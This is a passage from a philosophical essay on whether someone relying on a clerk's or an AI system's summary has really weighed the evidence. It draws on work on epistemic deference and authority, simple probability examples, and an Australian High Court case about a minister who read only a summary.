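That argument applies only partly to summaries. Hardwig's layperson defers because the expert understands something the layperson doesn't. The judge could understand the surveyor's report as well as her clerk, and lacks only the time. Hardwig's service-station attendant, who checks the oil and reports that it is fine, is a closer match. We believe the attendant without thinking of them as an expert, because the check is simple. Choosing which parts of a file matter is harder to delegate than checking the oil, because the right choice depends on the legal question and on what else the judge will hear.

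Hardwig's formula also requires good reasons for trust. The judge may have hired the clerk, read their earlier work and caught some of their mistakes. Someone reading an AI summary may have only a general impression that the product is good, and omissions that nobody notices won't change that impression.

Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, acting in bad faith or under pressure from colleagues. He notes that these doubts matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. A person who reads only a summary is in a layperson's position even on a subject she knows well, because she can't check how the summary selected its evidence without seeing the source.

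### Trust that depends on conditions

Both arguments are partly right, which suggests that reading a summary counts as weighing the evidence only under some conditions. The obvious ones are that the reader knows how the summarizer selected the material, can ask questions about it, and sometimes looks at the originals.

Knowing how the clerk selects evidence helps the judge decide how confident to be. Asking questions can help more, because the answers can bring missing evidence into the verdict. If the judge asks whether anyone independent inspected the roof, she can give the surveyor's report its full weight. But she has to think of the question, and someone new to building disputes might not. Checking some of the originals helps her assess how reliable the clerk is, and occasionally reveals something that changes the verdict.

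*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes three conditions for relying on a system's output: humility about what the system doesn't know, access for users who want to evaluate what it offers, and resistance to injustice. The second draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who must be competent and show some detectable sign of it. Summaries do badly on this condition because a memorandum that omits the surveyor's report can look just as competent as one that includes it. The sign therefore has to come from outside the text, such as from a list of the documents the clerk left out.

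The condition about injustice concerns people whose words or experience are regularly discounted. It matters for public consultations, where AI summaries captured unusual opinions less well than common ones. An official who understands the system's general error rate could still pass this disadvantage on to the people affected.

### Whether an expert's word replaces your own reasons

Even when trust in an authority is justified, philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's belief should replace them, which she calls preemption. Lackey (2018) sets out and criticizes her views in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light because the law requires it. She still has other reasons, such as being in a hurry, but they no longer count towards her decision.

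The main argument for preemption is about track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, then each time you overrule it you swap a better judgment for a worse one. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on 75% of their guesses, which makes them right less often:

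0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

Lackey replies that a person could match the rats without discarding any reasons, by letting the authority's word outweigh them every time. A person could even do better by following the authority except when its advice is highly doubtful. Suppose an expert is right in 90 cases out of 100. You overrule the expert in four cases and are right to do so in three of them:

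90 + 3 − 1 = 92

You do better by overruling the expert whenever you are right more than half the times you do it. Zagzebski accepts that some advice is too absurd to follow. If a doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you could stop treating the doctor as an authority. But Lackey points out that you can recognize absurd advice only by comparing it with what you already know, which is a kind of weighing. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, in which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

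Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose word is one piece of evidence among others. Jurors already do this when they hear experts from both sides and then reach their own verdict.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI and sides with Lackey. Lange argues that preemption is riskier with AI because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, and users may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know. Lange recommends that users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage. They should hold back if the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, if the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparable authority disagrees, or if they have reasons that the system probably didn't consider. Lange thinks few current systems have earned even this conditional deference.

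### When the summary looks like the reasons themselves

The judge weighs the evidence listed in the clerk's memorandum, which contains no verdict for her to defer to, so she seems to be treating the clerk as an adviser. But she has also accepted on trust, perhaps without noticing, that nothing in the rest of the file would change the result.

On that hidden point, the memorandum works much as Zagzebski says authority does. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists "content-independence" among the features of authority, meaning that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person relying on it would have had reason to do the same. Similarly, if the clerk had picked the other three items, the judge would have accepted those as the important ones.

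A judge who relies on a summary is in one respect worse off than the follower in Zagzebski's account of preemption. The follower has conscientiously judged that the authority will do better, and she sets aside reasons that she still has. The judge may not have decided that the summarizer will do better, and she never had the reasons the summary left out. McMyler adds, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, that Zagzebski's first examples concern trust in how another person forms a belief. An AI system that summarizes the case file may never have formed a belief about who should win.

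Lackey's model is therefore the better guide, provided the judge applies it to the selection as well as to the items. She should treat the memorandum as a witness's account of the file, and ask how good a witness the clerk is. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which is about how AI models should judge users' arguments, distinguishes verification from testimony. A reader can verify a mathematical proof by inspecting it, whoever wrote it, but how far to believe testimony depends partly on who gives it and why. A summary resembles a proof because the reasons are on the page, but the claim that they are the important ones is testimony.

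If a model wrote the summary, it isn't clear that anyone has given that testimony. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something is an action, and that only a moral agent can answer for an action. They conclude that a machine's output isn't testimony, because the machine can't be held to account for it. A master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, makes the more practical proposal that we model AI systems as if they were testifiers, without claiming that they are.

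Ted Mark suggests another answer in an abstract from a conference booklet published by UC Irvine (2026). A language model could reliably report what some speaker would say in response to a prompt, and one condition for believing the report is that the speaker is an authority on the subject. An AI memorandum might then count as a report of what a careful clerk would have written. The advantage is that the judge can check whether careful clerks do write memoranda like it from similar files.

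A reader can have good reasons to trust something that isn't a moral agent. Zagzebski herself counts thermometers as authorities. But we know what a thermometer is supposed to measure, and a second one can confirm the reading, whereas there is no agreed measure of what matters in a file. Philosophers also disagree about how much standing to give AI. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, while Rico Hauswald, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), argues that they can be authorities in a functional sense. The 2026 paper also cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. But readers who scrutinize a summary's reasoning still can't examine the evidence it leaves out.

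The conference paper *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026) treats trust separately from autonomy, which concerns what makes a belief your own. On a common account, a belief is your own if you hold it for reasons you understand and could explain. The judge who finds for the builder easily meets this condition, since she can explain the form, the message and the photographs. If her verdict still seems to belong partly to the clerk, the account needs a further condition, such as some control over which reasons she sees.

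### A clerk's memorandum and an AI memorandum

Two questions help to show who is doing the weighing:

1. Would the verdict change if the evidence in the file changed in a way that ought to matter?
2. Would the verdict change if the judge read a different memorandum that was just as faithful?

If the judge is weighing the evidence, the answers should be yes and no.

For the first question, suppose the surveyor had traced the leak to an old chimney that the builder never touched. The report's strength changes from −5 to +5, which raises the total from −2 to +8, so the builder should now win. If the clerk always includes independent inspections, along with the form and the message, the judge's total is 0 for the original file and +10 for the altered one, and her verdict changes as it should. If the clerk always picks the builder's three best items, her total is +6 for the original file and +10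 for the altered one, so the builder wins either way.

For the second question, a clerk can choose three of the six items in 20 ways. Thirteen of the resulting memoranda lead to a verdict for the homeowner, as the whole file does, and seven lead to a verdict for the builder. All seven leave out the surveyor's report, which is the strongest item. As long as the clerk includes that report, the judge will reach the same verdict as from the whole file, even if the other two items aren't the next best.

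The comparison should cover only memoranda that competent clerks might actually write. If the judge failed whenever some strange memorandum could have changed her mind, she would almost always fail in close cases, which would be unfair. But if competent clerks' memoranda would lead to different verdicts, the case is too close to decide from a summary, and she should open the file.

Neither question is enough alone. A judge who always finds for homeowners would reach the same verdict from any memorandum, but would also ignore any change in the evidence. A judge with one excellent clerk might respond correctly to every change and still have reached a different verdict with another competent clerk. Hardwig can fairly call that judge's reliance on the clerk rational, and the critic can still say that the clerk did much of the weighing. If a verdict follows the evidence and doesn't depend on one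 person's selection, that seems enough to say that the judge has weighed the evidence, even though she read only a summary.

Suppose an AI system writes the memorandum, and it happens to match the clerk's word for word. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that identical texts can deserve different responses, because how we should respond to a text depends on the process that produced it. The two questions show why, since we can't tell from the words on the page what the writer would have produced from another file, or what another writer would have produced from this one.

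The judge has some advantages over someone who relies on a model's summary, because she can ask the clerk why an item is missing and the clerk has a reputation to lose. A model can also produce a fluent answer to that question, but models' stated priorities have poorly predicted what their summaries keep.

AI has an advantage of its own, because the tests are cheap to run. A court could alter the surveyor's finding in a copy of the file and generate a new memorandum in minutes, or generate ten from the original. A clerk would remember the first version and has other work to do. Ten runs prove less than they seem to, however. Even if all ten include the surveyor's report, the true rate of omission could be as high as about 26%, since a model with that rate would still include it ten times running about once in twenty attempts:

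0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Ten memoranda from one model also share its habits, so the second question calls for other models or people as well.

Court procedure protects the judge more than either kind of memorandum does, because the homeowner's lawyer will bring up the surveyor's report even if the clerk leaves it out. The councillor has no opposing lawyers, and the judge loses some of that protection if she reads the lawyers' arguments only in AI summaries. Courts already have to think about this. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) describes a panel, hosted by a legal software company, in which three judges discussed how judges' offices use generative AI and which responsibilities a judge should never delegate.

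### What a signature shows

The Australian case began when the government cancelled the visa of Joseph McQueen, a US citizen, and he asked the immigration minister to reverse the decision. Officials gave the minister 213 pages of documents, including submissions from McQueen and his supporters, along with a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. The minister signed the draft, which stated that he had considered McQueen's case and documents, but the courts found that he had read only the summary and the draft.

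Two lower courts ruled that a minister who chose to decide personally had to read what McQueen had submitted. All seven judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed, holding that the minister could rely on the summary alone if it was accurate and gave a full account of the essential content. The court did not accept the signed statement as accurate, but the decision stood. The signature showed whose decision it was and what reasons he had adopted, but not that he had read the evidence.

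The lower court had pointed out that McQueen's handwritten plea about his children might make a different impression from an official's summary of it. The High Court agreed, but treated such differences as matters of detail. A summary that softens the tone of its source could therefore be lawful and still make a plea less persuasive. However, the High Court recognized that a summary may be unsuitable if it removes the force of an argument.

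The law is much stricter about important omissions. In an earlier case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), the High Court held that officials may leave out insignificant facts. But if they leave out a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister has not considered it, and a court can set the decision aside. A decision on the roof that ignored the surveyor could be set aside under this rule, even if the decision-maker had sincerely relied on the summary.

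The rule works only if someone finds the omission. McQueen and his lawyers knew what he had submitted, so they could compare it with the summary, and they identified no important point missing. People affected by a private AI summary may never see it. The case also concerned summaries by officials, whose knowledge the law treats as the minister's own. It doesn't settle whether courts should treat an AI system's output the same way.

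Many organizations require a person to approve what an AI system recommends. Lange's argument for such oversight is that people can notice when the system is outside its area or has missed something. A reviewer who has read only the summary can do the first but will rarely manage the second, and adding more reviewers barely helps. Suppose half the serious faults in a set of decisions are visible in the summaries and half are omissions that leave no trace. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of the visible faults, three reviewers together catch this share of all the faults:

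0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47%

No number of reviewers could get past 50%. One reviewer who compared each summary with its source, and caught half of the omissions as the unaided clinicians did, would reach 55%:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55%

Someone who took part in the original events may seem a better reviewer, but a summary can also distort what such a person remembers.

Signing makes a person responsible, which gives them a reason to check. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource intellectual work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product. But Sparrow et al. worry that people may be blamed for claims they never really made. Both can happen when an organization asks someone to sign something without giving them time to read it.

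Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is the word of a reliable colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda hasn't seen the test results and can't answer the patient's questions. Lackey concludes that an expert should be able to respond to challenges to such a statement before making it. A judge who has read a memorandum is better prepared than Matilda, since she can explain every item in it. But she couldn't answer if the homeowner asked why she hadn't believed the surveyor.

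New rules tend to address invented material. Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) describes a New York bill that would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in written decisions. A judge who overlooked a real surveyor's report because an AI memorandum had left it out would not break that rule. Signers could make their signatures more informative simply by stating what they had read. The minister could then have signed a true statement that he had read the 13-page summary and the draft reasons but none of the documents behind them.
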